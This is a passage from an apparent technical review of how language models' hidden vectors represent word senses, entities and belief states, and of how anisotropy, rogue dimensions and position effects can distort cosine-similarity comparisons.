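Success at nearest-neighbour sense classification is weaker evidence for separate codes than it looks, because nearest neighbours can share a sense even when the vectors don't form separate clusters. Flair beat the most-frequent-sense baseline by almost ten points, although its vectors for "bank" formed hardly any visible clusters. Similarity also depends on more than sense. In one error, the method confused a "grass bank" with a "river bank", apparently because both sentences described soldiers and weapons.

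### Words with one sense and words with several

Garí Soler and Apidianaki made a more controlled comparison of 418 English words with one sense and 418 with several. They computed the self-similarity of each one-sense word over ten sentences, and that of each word with several senses over its single-sense, random and balanced sets of ten sentences.

In every layer of BERT, self-similarity was highest for the one-sense words. Among the words with several senses, it was highest in the single-sense sets, lower in the random sets and lowest in the balanced sets. The second comparison is more informative because all three sets contain the same words, with the same frequencies and the same entries in BERT's embedding table. Self-similarity still falls as the mix of senses becomes more even.

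Among words with several senses, self-similarity was highest for those with two or three senses, lower for those with four to six, and lowest for those with more than six. French, Spanish and Greek models also separated one-sense words from the rest, but self-similarity differed much less among their three groups of words with several senses than it did in English.

A word with several senses has lower self-similarity than a one-sense word, even when all ten sentences use it in the same sense. Garí Soler and Apidianaki suggest that such words appeared in more varied contexts during BERT's training, and that this variety affects their vectors in any sentence.

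The toy example of "bank" shows one way this could happen. "Bank" starts at (2, 2), between money and water, and the word "savings" moves it to (3, 1). In a financial sentence without such a clue, it might stay at (2, 2), so the two financial uses would have a cosine similarity of 0.89. A word with only a financial sense could start at (4, 0) and stay there in both sentences, giving a similarity of 1. A word with several senses depends more on context, so its vectors vary with the strength of the clues even across uses with the same sense.

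The sentences themselves may also be part of the explanation. Garí Soler and Apidianaki repeated the measurement with context2vec, an older model, using vectors that represent only the words around the target. The average similarity was 0.40 for one-sense words and 0.38, 0.37 and 0.35 for the single-sense, random and balanced sets. The differences are small but follow the same order as in BERT, so the contexts of one-sense words were already slightly more alike. Frequency may also be a cause, because the words with several senses were much more common. The comparison that matched words for frequency used the random sets, so it does not rule out an effect of frequency on the single-sense sets.

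Garí Soler and Apidianaki also clustered the vectors. They used 56 words with ten sentences each, and people had already rated how similar each word's meaning was in every pair of its sentences. People find some words easier to divide into senses than others. "Rock" means either stone or music, whereas "book" may mean an object or its content, and often means both. They measured how much the raters agreed about each word and compared this with the silhouette score of its BERT vectors after agglomerative clustering.

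The words with the clearest clusters in BERT's vectors tended to be the words whose uses people divide most consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.69. When the researchers clustered the human ratings themselves, the correlation was 0.80, so BERT's vectors came fairly close. This is probably the best evidence from the BERT period for the view that clusters follow meaning.

However, the figure of 0.69 makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. It comes from the best of BERT's 12 layers, and two other measures of cluster quality gave correlations with strengths of only 0.48 and 0.33. It is also based on comparing words with each other, and a word can have clearer clusters than most without having two separate codes.

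### Holding the meaning fixed

If clusters follow meaning, a word's vectors should stay similar when its meaning does not change. Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2022), in *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings*, tested this with pairs of short phrases that mean nearly the same thing. Their database also records which word in one phrase corresponds to which word in the other.

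When the same word appeared in both phrases and the two occurrences were aligned, their vectors in BERT's last layer were usually very similar. The word's number of dictionary senses made little difference, even for words with dozens of them. A difference in contexts may explain why Garí Soler and Apidianaki found lower self-similarity for such words. Two paraphrases often share most of their words, whereas ten sentences containing "room" may share little else. If words with several senses respond more strongly to context, the effect should be small when the context hardly changes.

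Burdick and colleagues also looked at words that appeared in both phrases without being aligned, and found similarities centred near 0.5. The gap between these similarities and those of aligned words is poor evidence about the effect of a change in meaning, because about 90% of the unaligned examples in their main sample were words such as "the", "of" and "to".

Their results also show that similarity can be low even when a word's meaning is the same. Across 2,181 aligned pairs, similarity tended to fall as the word's position in the two phrases differed more, with a rank correlation of -0.29. "Action" had a similarity of only 0.28 between "plans of action for the implementation" and "action plan for the implementation", where it has the same meaning but a different position and grammatical role. BERT might still have separate codes for "action" here, but they would represent its role rather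 than its sense.

### Entities and their names

More recently, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to larger, causal models and to people, places and organisations. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* covers GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, using about 160,000 sentences. It examines names that several entities share, such as "Georgia" for the country and the US state, and entities that have several names. A causal model processes a name without access to the words that follow it, so the researchers entered every sentence twice and took the vector from the second copy.

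For each entity, Sakata and colleagues formed a cluster around the centroid of its vectors and computed two scores. Purity, which resembles precision, is the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to the entity. Inverse purity, which resembles recall, is the share of the entity's vectors that fall inside the cluster. They combined the two scores and summarised the result over names of increasing difficulty. The models scored roughly 0.8 to 0.9 on shared names and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities with several names. In the smaller Llama-2, the score for shared names rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at layer 8, by which point the two Georgias were clearly separate.

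Entities with very different names were harder. The Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia has also played as Taugrés, and the smaller Llama-2 scored only 0.5 on it. Some evidence suggests that such splits affect the output. Sakata and colleagues asked the model about the founding of organisations and the location of their headquarters, using different names for each organisation. The most common answer made up 71% of the answers when the names were similar and 39% when they were very different. Separate codes would explain the drop, but so would training data that contained less about the rarer names.

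Sakata and colleagues computed these scores after reducing the models' hidden vectors to 20 dimensions, because even random vectors score almost perfectly when they have thousands of coordinates. The smaller Llama-2 still scored 0.90, only 3% less than with all 4,096 coordinates. The models' scores peaked about a fifth of the way through the layers. From these results, the researchers conclude that early layers contain the information that identifies an entity in a small linear subspace, meaning a limited set of directions.

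The reduction used linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. The random vectors used for comparison were drawn directly with 20 coordinates instead of being reduced this way, so they don't show how much separation the method would find in noise. The result is good evidence that some directions distinguish the two Georgias, but weaker evidence that comparing the original vectors by cosine similarity would reveal two clusters.

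### Word senses in work from 2026

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared ambiguous words in three causal models, GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, the newest of which date from 2024. In Qwen, the median similarity between a word's vectors in two senses was 0.62 in the early layers, 0.37 in the middle layers and 0.58 in the late layers. Similarity was also lowest in the middle layers of the other two models.

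As a control, the researchers compared words such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the median similarity was 0.78 for these pairs and 0.45 for words with two unrelated meanings. Changing only the word order therefore altered the vectors much less than changing both the sentence and the word's meaning.

The comparison does not isolate sense, because the two sentences for an ambiguous word also differed in vocabulary. In one example, "The bank of the river was muddy", the clue "river" comes after "bank", so it cannot affect a causal model's vector at "bank". A fairer control would use one sense of a word in two unrelated sentences, as Garí Soler and Apidianaki did.

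Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, came closer to Kolen's standard by testing how the network learns. They trained a model on one example to prefer the invented word "glam" to "duck" in "A ___ quacks", then measured how much the preference for "glam" had grown in other sentences where "duck" belonged. If the model has separate codes for duck the animal and duck the food, the preference should grow more in sentences about the animal than in sentences about the food.

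Rozner and Shain ran this test on 20 nouns with two to five senses each, in five models that, like BERT, read the text on both sides of a word. The score is the chance that two sentences that use a noun in the same sense affect each other more than two that use it in different senses, so 0.5 means that sense has no effect. The trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.87, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 before training. Cosine similarity scored between 0.71 and 0.89 on this task, although they used the sense labels to choose its best layer.

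This is the strongest evidence so far that the division matters to the network. What a model learned about a word in one sense carried over mainly to other uses of the word in that sense, as it should if the senses have separate codes. But the score does not require a sharp boundary between senses. If learning spread to other contexts and weakened as they became less similar, sentences with the same sense would still affect each other more.

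Separate sense codes can also be added by design. *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) adds explicit sense vectors to already trained causal models. It argues that ordinary hidden vectors contain rich information about words, but in a form that is hard to separate or manipulate. If so, several senses of "bank" may be present in a model without forming codes that are easy to pick out.

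Elman's networks did not settle whether a word has a separate code for each use or one code plus a shift that all words share. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) addresses this by dividing hidden vectors into a part for the word, a part for its class, such as noun or verb, and an interaction specific to that word in that class. If "watch" the noun and "watch" the verb differed only by a shift common to all nouns and verbs, the interaction would be zero. In the six models studied, the interaction was below 0.01 on the paper's scale at the input and rose with depth to between 0.05 and 0.24. Little of it came from the surrounding context, even at the deepest layer. In the deeper layers, then, a shared shift cannot fully explain how a word's vectors differ between classes.

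## The view that a token's vectors vary continuously

The continuous view is consistent with all the BERT results on word senses, including the plots with visible groups. On this view, the groups are only the denser parts of one cloud of vectors, and a word has no definite number of codes.

### Ethayarajh's argument

Ethayarajh made an early case for this view using BERT, GPT-2 and the recurrent model ELMo. He measured how similar a word's vectors were across contexts and subtracted the average similarity of random words at each layer. In all three models, the adjusted similarity tended to fall from one layer to the next. By GPT-2's last layer, two occurrences of a word were hardly more alike than two random words.

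The fall is not perfectly steady. Garí Soler and Apidianaki found that self-similarity in BERT peaks again at layer 11 of 12. They suggest that the last layers recover the identity of the input word to make a prediction. They also did not subtract a baseline, which may contribute to the peak, since Ethayarajh found that even unrelated words have unusually similar vectors in BERT's second-to-last layer.

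Ethayarajh found that the function words "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarities at every layer, although they have few senses. Ethayarajh concluded that variation in a word's vectors comes from the variety of its contexts rather than its number of senses, and that the models do not simply pick from a finite set of sense vectors.

This is a strong argument against one code per dictionary sense, but it does not show that the variation is continuous. The vectors for "the" could form dozens of tight groups, perhaps one for each kind of noun that follows it. Ethayarajh also goes too far in dismissing the number of senses. Verbs have especially many senses, so Garí Soler and Apidianaki repeated their comparison with the same mix of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each group, and words with more senses still had lower self-similarity. Variety of context and number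 of senses both seem to affect how much a word's vectors vary.

### What the variance figure rules out

Ethayarajh also asked how much of a word's variation a single direction can explain. The measure is

share explained = σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix containing the word's vectors. The numerator is the sum of the vectors' squared components along the best single direction, and the denominator is the sum of their squared lengths. A word with one fixed vector would score 1. After subtracting the score for random words, Ethayarajh found an average below 5% in every layer of every model, and took this as further evidence against a finite set of sense vectors.

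Taken at face value, the figure rules out one fixed vector per word. It also rules out a small set of fixed vectors, because two vectors at right angles, each used half the time, would score 50%.

However, the reported figures do not seem to match the formula. For vectors of equal length, the formula gives at least their average cosine similarity. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, random words had an average similarity of about 0.6, and occurrences of the same word were more alike than that. Yet the average score before any subtraction was only around 30%. The percentages probably measure variation around each word's mean vector, which standard software for this kind of analysis usually reports.

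If so, a low score means only that the variation spreads over many directions. Even vectors clustered tightly around one fixed vector could score below 5%, so the fall in self-similarity is better evidence against a fixed vector.

A word with two clear clusters could also have a low score. Suppose its vectors have 768 coordinates, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1. The word has two equally common senses, and one of them adds 8 to the first coordinate. The variance of that coordinate is then 1 + 16 = 17, out of a total of 784, so the best single direction explains about 2% of the variance. But the two groups are centered eight standard deviations apart on that coordinate, with almost no vectors between them.

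### Unrelated and related meanings

Each view may be right about different words. Linguists distinguish homonyms, whose meanings are unrelated, from polysemes, whose senses are related. "Bark" is a homonym, since the sound a dog makes is unrelated to the covering of a tree. "Shade" is a polyseme, whose senses include shelter from the sun and a variety of a colour.

In *Shades of meaning*, Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues (2023) took the vectors of "bark" and "shade" from the last layer of a large version of BERT, using 500 passages for each word. To label the word's meaning in each passage, they machine-translated the passages into Italian, which has different words for the two kinds of bark. This gave two meanings for "bark" and 14 for "shade", and the labels agreed well with those of human judges.

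The vectors for "bark" formed two groups with very few links between near neighbours in different groups. Those for "shade" formed several groups that ran into one another. The average cosine similarities differed much less than the plots might suggest:

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "Bark" | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| "Shade" | 0.55 | 0.51 |

A simple classifier trained on the human labels told the two meanings of "bark" apart 98% of the time, even though the gap between them was only 0.08. Groups can be far apart in one direction while differing little overall, as in the example with 768 coordinates. The same classifier chose the right meaning of "shade" 84% of the time, so a word's vectors can contain a lot of information about its sense even when the groups overlap.

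Cevoli and colleagues also compared 641 words in about 2.6 million passages. Homonyms and polysemes both had more widely spread vectors than unambiguous words, and the spread of polysemes was at least as large as that of homonyms. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the last comparison, partly because the dictionary distinction between the two types is subjective. Still, it suggests that the overall spread of a word's vectors doesn't reliably show whether they form separate groups.

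In *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, Haber and Poesio measured the same contrast with 28 nouns in short, controlled sentences. People rated from 0 to 1 how similar a noun's meaning was in two sentences, and the ratings averaged 0.89 for the same sense, 0.73 for related senses and 0.17 for unrelated meanings. The cosine similarities in the last layer of BERT Large were 0.79, 0.72 and 0.44. Two related senses were therefore almost as similar as two uses of one sense, while unrelated meanings were much less similar.

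"Magazine" shows both patterns. Clustering separated its storage meaning from the three senses connected with publishing, and within those three the publisher was closest to the content. But related senses did not always overlap. The method consistently separated the animal from the meat for words such as "lamb", but consistently failed to separate the drink from its container for words such as "beer". Haber and Poesio used only two sentences per sense, too few to show whether there are real gaps. They also had to leave out GPT-2, a causal model, because every sentence had only "The" before the noun.

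The evidence suggests that the vectors of homonyms form separate groups, while those of many polysemes vary more gradually. Since polysemes are much more common, the continuous view probably describes more of the vocabulary, at least in BERT.

### Belief states

Theory also gives a reason to expect continuous variation, even for symbols with no meaning. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Someone who sees only the symbols usually can't be sure of the current state, but can work out a probability for each state. These probabilities make up a belief state. To predict the symbols as well as possible, a network needs whatever information in the belief state affects what comes next.

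If *b* is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after seeing symbol *x* is

b′ = bT⁽ˣ⁾ / (bT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains, for each pair of states, the probability of emitting *x* and moving from the first state to the second. The denominator, where **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-state process simple enough to work through by hand. In the version used here, every choice has even odds. In state A, the process always emits a 1, then either stays in A or moves to B. In state B, it either emits a 1 and stays, or emits a 0 and returns to A.

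A 0 always leads to A, so after a 0 the observer knows the state. After one 1, A and B are equally likely. A second 1 can then occur in three ways, each with probability 1/4: the process was in A and stayed, was in A and moved to B, or was in B and stayed. Only the first leaves it in A, so the probability of A is 1/3. In general, after *n* 1s in a row it is 1/(n + 1).

| 1s since the last 0 | Probability of A | Probability that the next symbol is 0 | Share of all 1s |
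|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 33% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 25% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 17% |
| 4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 10% |

A network that predicts this process well needs different vectors for the symbol 1, because the odds of the next symbol differ from row to row. If it arranges the vectors along a line by the probability of A, they will lie at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, getting closer together towards 0. With a little noise, a clustering algorithm might put the 1s that directly follow a 0 in one group and the rest in another. The gap between the groups would be real, but the network would place all the vectors by a single rule.

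### When the set of beliefs is finite

In *Divergent Predictive States*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) explain when this endless series of beliefs arises. A process is unifilar if the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state. An observer who has identified the state of a unifilar process never loses track of it, so in the long run there are no more beliefs than states. The machine that checks whether a string has an even number of 1s is unifilar, and an observer who knows where it started needs only two beliefs at the symbol 1. The two-state process above isn't unifilar, because a 1 emitted from A can lead to either state.

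Without this property, the set of beliefs is usually infinite, even for a process with two or three states, and often forms a fractal. But infinitely many beliefs do not always require infinitely many codes. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe a process with two hidden states and infinitely many beliefs that outputs only fair coin flips. All the beliefs lead to the same prediction, so a network could ignore the differences between them.

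### Belief states in trained networks

Shai and colleagues tested the theory on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, three symbols and a fractal set of beliefs. They trained a small transformer to predict the process's output, ran the network on all possible inputs, and calculated the correct belief for each one. They used linear regression to look for the beliefs in the last layer's hidden vectors, which have 64 numbers each. Projected onto one two-dimensional plane, the vectors closely reproduced the fractal.

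Regression can find patterns by chance when vectors have many coordinates, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression placed every point near the centre and the fractal disappeared.

When the beliefs form a fractal, the choice between clusters and a continuum is less clear. Seeing the symbol A changes every earlier belief by the same rule, so the beliefs after A form a shrunken, distorted copy of the whole fractal. That copy contains three smaller ones, one for each symbol that could have come before A, and each of those contains three more. If the copies do not overlap, a researcher could find three, nine or 27 groups in the vectors for A, depending on how closely they looked.

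The theory predicts a finite number of groups for other processes. Shai and colleagues also used one that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Several of its 36 belief states give the same odds for the next symbol, but the network still distinguished those states. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, compared with 31% for distances between next-symbol predictions. The researchers could recover these beliefs only by joining the vectors from all layers, so someone comparing vectors at any one layer might have missed the groups.

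These results show that a linear map can recover belief states from hidden vectors. Cosine similarity between the complete vectors might not reveal the same arrangement, because it also depends on directions that the regression discards. Shai and colleagues also say that they did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to carry out the updates.

In the 2026 paper, Shai and colleagues tested how a network tracks several things at once by running five processes in parallel and combining their outputs into a single token at each step. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take only 10. After training, 11 dimensions explained 95% of the variation in the hidden vectors, though the network had room for far more. The directions for different processes were nearly at right angles to each other.

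A token's vectors in such a network vary continuously in several independent ways. Cosine similarity combines all of this variation into one number, so two vectors could represent the same belief about one process and still have low similarity because they represent different beliefs about the other four.

The evidence from language is thinner. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), researchers generated text under the influence of a hidden variable with eight states and trained a language model on it. A linear map recovered the probabilities of the eight states from the model's hidden vectors, though with more noise than an ideal observer would have. A control model without this training predicted the current state better than chance but did not track the probabilities.

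*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for belief states in large language models that were not trained to have them. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and a test in which the researchers intervened on the network. According to the paper, the search can also produce false positives, because several features that each cover a different part of one ordinary variable can look like a set of beliefs. It is therefore still unclear whether belief states explain much of the variation in the vectors for a word such as "bank".

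### How far one word's vectors extend

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, tested whether a word's vectors, however they are arranged, stay in a region of their own or mix with those of other words. They used Qwen3-8B, a causal model with 36 layers. Each of their datasets had 10,000 passages ending in a noun. Some used a few nouns many times, and others used thousands of nouns a few times each. For every vector, the researchers took as many nearest neighbours as there were other occurrences of the same noun, then counted how many of those neighbours came from that noun.

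In the early and middle layers, the proportion was close to 1 in every dataset. If the vectors for a noun with several meanings, such as "bark", formed two groups with another noun's vectors between them, the proportion for "bark" would fall. Such cases must be uncommon among the nouns in the study. A noun's vectors may still split into groups, but these are usually closer to each other than to the vectors of other nouns.

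Osman and colleagues also estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which vectors vary. Nouns at first seemed to have a higher dimension than prepositions, but the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind and 400 occurrences per word, prepositions had the higher dimension. The second estimate relied mostly on comparisons between occurrences of the same word, so it suggests that a preposition's vectors vary in more ways than a noun's. This agrees with Ethayarajh's finding about function words and comes from a much newer model. It is also hard to reconcile with each preposition having only a few fixed vectors, though the vectors could still form loose clusters.

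In the last layers, the share of neighbours that were the same noun fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the datasets with the most nouns, which is still far above chance. Osman and colleagues do not fully understand the decline. One plausible reason is that the last layers prepare the next-token prediction, so contexts with similar continuations get similar vectors even if they end in different words. A split in a noun's vectors at those layers could then reflect what is likely to follow the noun more than what the noun means.

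## The view that cosine similarity misreports the geometry

Researchers who find separate codes and those who find one continuous cloud mostly rely on the cosine similarity between hidden vectors. Others argue that this measure is often misleading because it can hide a real split or produce one that has little to do with the symbol.

### A direction that all tokens share

Anisotropy can be extreme. Ethayarajh found that in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of random tokens is about 0.6 in layers 2 through 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

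A cosine similarity of 0.95 between two uses of "bank" would be high if random pairs of tokens averaged 0. If random pairs averaged 0.99, the two uses would be less alike than an average random pair. Subtracting the random-pair average gives 0.95 in the first case and -0.04 in the second.

However, subtracting the average vector does not restore a split that a shared direction has compressed. Suppose two hidden vectors for "bank" are (10, 1, 0) and (10, -1, 0.2). Their dot product is 99 and each has a length of about 10.05, so their cosine similarity is 0.98. If the average hidden vector over a large sample of text is (10, 0, 0.1), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, -0.1) and (0, -1, 0.1), which have a similarity of -1. The two uses differ from the average in opposite directions, but the large first coordinate hid this in the original similarity.

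The average has to come from a large sample of tokens. In this example it happens to equal the average of the two vectors being compared, and subtracting the average of any two different vectors from each of them leaves a pair with a similarity of -1, however alike they were. A third vector, (10, 0.8, 0.2), makes a better test. Its similarity to (10, 1, 0) is 0.9996 before the subtraction and 0.975 after it, so these two really are alike. Centring a symbol's vectors on their own mean causes the same problem in larger samples. If the *n* centred vectors have equal lengths, their self-similarity is -1/(n - 1), whatever it was before.

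*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures the shared direction directly, by dividing the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. A value near 1 means that one direction dominates. For the first two "bank" vectors, the value is 0.995.

Anisotropy also depends on which of a network's vectors the researcher compares. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a language model that keeps a running state instead of using attention. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the final states had an average similarity of 0.9999. The averages of the network's token outputs had a similarity of 0.453.

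The text matters as well. Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, studied tokens that follow thousands of others. They shuffled the earlier text and compared each token's new vector, h′, with its original vector, h:

calibrated similarity = average of cos(h, h′) - A

Here A is the average similarity of random pairs of vectors drawn from both versions of the text. A low score means that the distant text strongly affects the token's vector. Sun and Hsieh found that A rose as the preceding text became harder to compress, even when the tokens compared stayed the same. This happened in every kind of model they tested, though the effect was weaker in the largest. A baseline from ordinary prose would therefore be too low for contexts made of shuffled words, and a study of invented facts should take its baseline from the same invented text.

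### One coordinate can decide which tokens look alike

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced anisotropy to individual coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

For the first two "bank" vectors, the first coordinate contributes 0.99 to the cosine similarity, the second -0.01 and the third nothing. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens in the transformers BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet. Each vector had 768 coordinates, so an even split would give each one about 0.13% of the total.

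In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine similarity. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates accounted for 97%. Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates rogue dimensions. The largest one in XLNet's last layer has an average value of 180, while the other coordinates average close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

A large but constant coordinate does limited harm, because it raises every similarity by a similar amount and the rest of the vector still determines which pairs are most alike. If a large coordinate varies, it can determine that ranking by itself. To tell the two cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinate, recalculated the similarity of every pair, and measured how much of the variance in the original similarities the new ones explained (r²).

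| | One coordinate removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In BERT's layer 11 and XLNet's layer 12, one coordinate almost entirely determined which tokens had high cosine similarity. At the input layer, removing the top coordinate made almost no difference except in RoBERTa.

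These figures come from pairs of random tokens, and pairs of the same token might be less sensitive. But the figures still cast doubt on some of the BERT results, such as Garí Soler and Apidianaki's peak in self-similarity at layer 11. In that layer, a single coordinate accounts for 88% of the average similarity between random tokens, so the peak may reflect that coordinate more than the words. Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated Ethayarajh's analyses without the rogue dimensions and found the results extremely sensitive to them.

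The problem persists in newer models. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested how well 19 similarity measures matched labels of sentence similarity on 19 networks, including Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B. In nine of the networks, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance (41% in GPT-2). For these nine, comparing the rank order of the coordinates instead of their values raised the correlation with the labels by 0.053 on average. In the other ten, no measure beat cosine similarity by a useful margin.

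The benefit of switching measures had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in the top coordinate, but only 0.69 with the average similarity of random pairs. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) also treats average similarity as incomplete and adds a score for how evenly the variance is spread over all dimensions. A researcher who checks only the anisotropy baseline may therefore miss a rogue dimension. Parupudi compared whole sentences, so the size of the effect on one token's vectors is not yet known.

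Rogue dimensions also occur outside text models. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found them in the speech model wav2vec2, where random vectors had an average similarity of 0.46.

### Whether the network needs these coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether rogue dimensions affect the network's output enough to justify their weight in cosine similarity. They set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the network's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated similarity did not have a comparably large effect on the predictions. Removing them changed very little in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, while the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer.

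Later work makes this look less general. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight newer models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, they found between 4 and 38 last-layer coordinates, out of several thousand, that had extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Zeroing all of these coordinates reduced Qwen-14B's accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.9% to 32.2%, and the Llama model's from 49.2% to 41.8%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points in any model. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, however, zeroing the extreme coordinates also had little effect.

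In most of the models, these coordinates made common tokens more likely. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the extreme coordinates of Pythia-12B, its most frequent prediction by far was "the". The two studies are compatible, because they chose the coordinates by different rules, and Macocco and colleagues removed them together instead of one at a time. Still, a researcher can't assume an extreme coordinate is noise. If two groups of vectors for "bank" differ mainly in such coordinates, the network may be preparing to predict a common word in one group of contexts and a rarer word in the other. The network would then be doing something different in each group, but that would be a poor reason to say it has two codes for "bank".

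### Standardisation and its limits

Standardisation puts every coordinate on the same scale. For each coordinate,

z = (x - μ) / σ

where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over a large sample of tokens. Subtracting the mean alone is often not enough. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it did little for the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the rogue dimensions there vary so much.

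Timkey and van Schijndel judged each correction by whether it brought similarities between words closer to human ratings. Standardisation worked best, improving the match in all but the early layers of BERT. The late layers, which had seemed to contain little about word meaning, then did about as well as the middle ones. But to get one vector per word, they averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences. The test therefore shows that standardisation helps when comparing different words, but leaves open whether it more accurately shows how one word's vectors divide into groups.

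Computing μ and σ from the symbol's own vectors can remove most of the evidence for a real split. Take the earlier example in which one of a word's two senses adds 8 to the first of 768 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. Before standardisation, the average squared distance between vectors is 1,600 across senses and 1,536 within a sense, a difference of about 4%. The split raises the first coordinate's variance to 17, so standardising on these vectors shrinks that coordinate by a factor of √17, and the difference falls to about 0.25%. Computing μ and σ from a large sample of other tokens avoids this, unless the same coordinate varies just as much among them.

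Even with a suitable sample, standardisation gives equal weight to a coordinate that barely varies and one the network relies on. Removing the directions with the most variance has a similar drawback. In the nine networks with a dominant coordinate, Parupudi found that removing the top ten directions raised the correlation between cosine similarity and the sentence labels from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions had far less effect. In the other ten networks, removing the top directions made cosine similarity slightly worse, because those directions contained useful information.

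Standardising extreme coordinates changes some results more than others. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) compared idioms such as "eager beaver" with synonyms such as "hardworking person". As a check, it standardised the three most extreme coordinates in each model and correlated the new similarities with the original ones. Most correlations were above 0.85, but the correlation was 0.79 for BERT on Portuguese sentences that gave no clue to the meaning, and only 0.65 for Llama 2 on English sentences of that kind. In the Llama 2 case, the original similarities explain only about 42% of the variance in the new ones. Researchers should therefore report results both with and without standardisation.

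### Sentence order

Some misleading splits come from the contexts, and standardisation does not necessarily remove them. BERT, for example, can take two sentences as one input. It marks them by adding one learned vector to every token in the first sentence and a different one to every token in the second. Each layer adds to the token's existing vector, so a rescaled copy of the mark can persist to the last layer. A word's vectors may then split into two groups just because the word was in the first sentence of some inputs and the second sentence of others.

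*What do you mean, BERT?* tested this by averaging a word's vectors separately for first and second sentences. Each group's vectors were closer to their own average than to the other group's, which the paper treats as evidence of a systematic shift. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a group's own average always has the lowest possible mean squared distance to its members. It would have fitted better even if BERT ignored sentence order. The paper also reports smaller differences for frequent words, which is what chance alone would produce, since averages over more vectors are more stable.

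In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers compared BERT's similarity scores for pairs of sentences with human ratings. Entering the two sentences together rather than separately lowered the correlation from 0.48 to 0.36 on one benchmark and from 0.59 to 0.37 on another. Entering them together also lets each sentence affect the other's vectors through attention, so the marks may not explain the whole drop. A shift due to sentence order is likely given how BERT works, but its size is uncertain.

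### The first token

Position has a much larger effect at the start of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average similarity above 0.99 between tokens in first position, compared with 0.62 between tokens elsewhere. If "bank" opens the input in some contexts and comes later in others, its vectors may fall into two groups for this reason alone. In a causal model, all the vectors in the first group would be identical, because no earlier tokens could change them.

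Researchers now link this to massive activations, a few coordinates with enormous values at a few tokens. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-4B in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. Up to layer 7, the first token's vector is about as long as the others. At layer 7 it becomes hundreds of times longer, and from then on it points in nearly the same direction whatever the input. Some models start every input with a special token, which would be the one affected, but Qwen3-4B does not, so the first word of the input is affected instead.

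*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports massive activations at the first token or at other tokens with little meaning, and finds that they appear once a single coordinate of the input to one particular layer passes a threshold. This would divide the vectors abruptly, with few in between. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), massive activations appear only in intermediate layers, so a split found only in those layers needs particular care.

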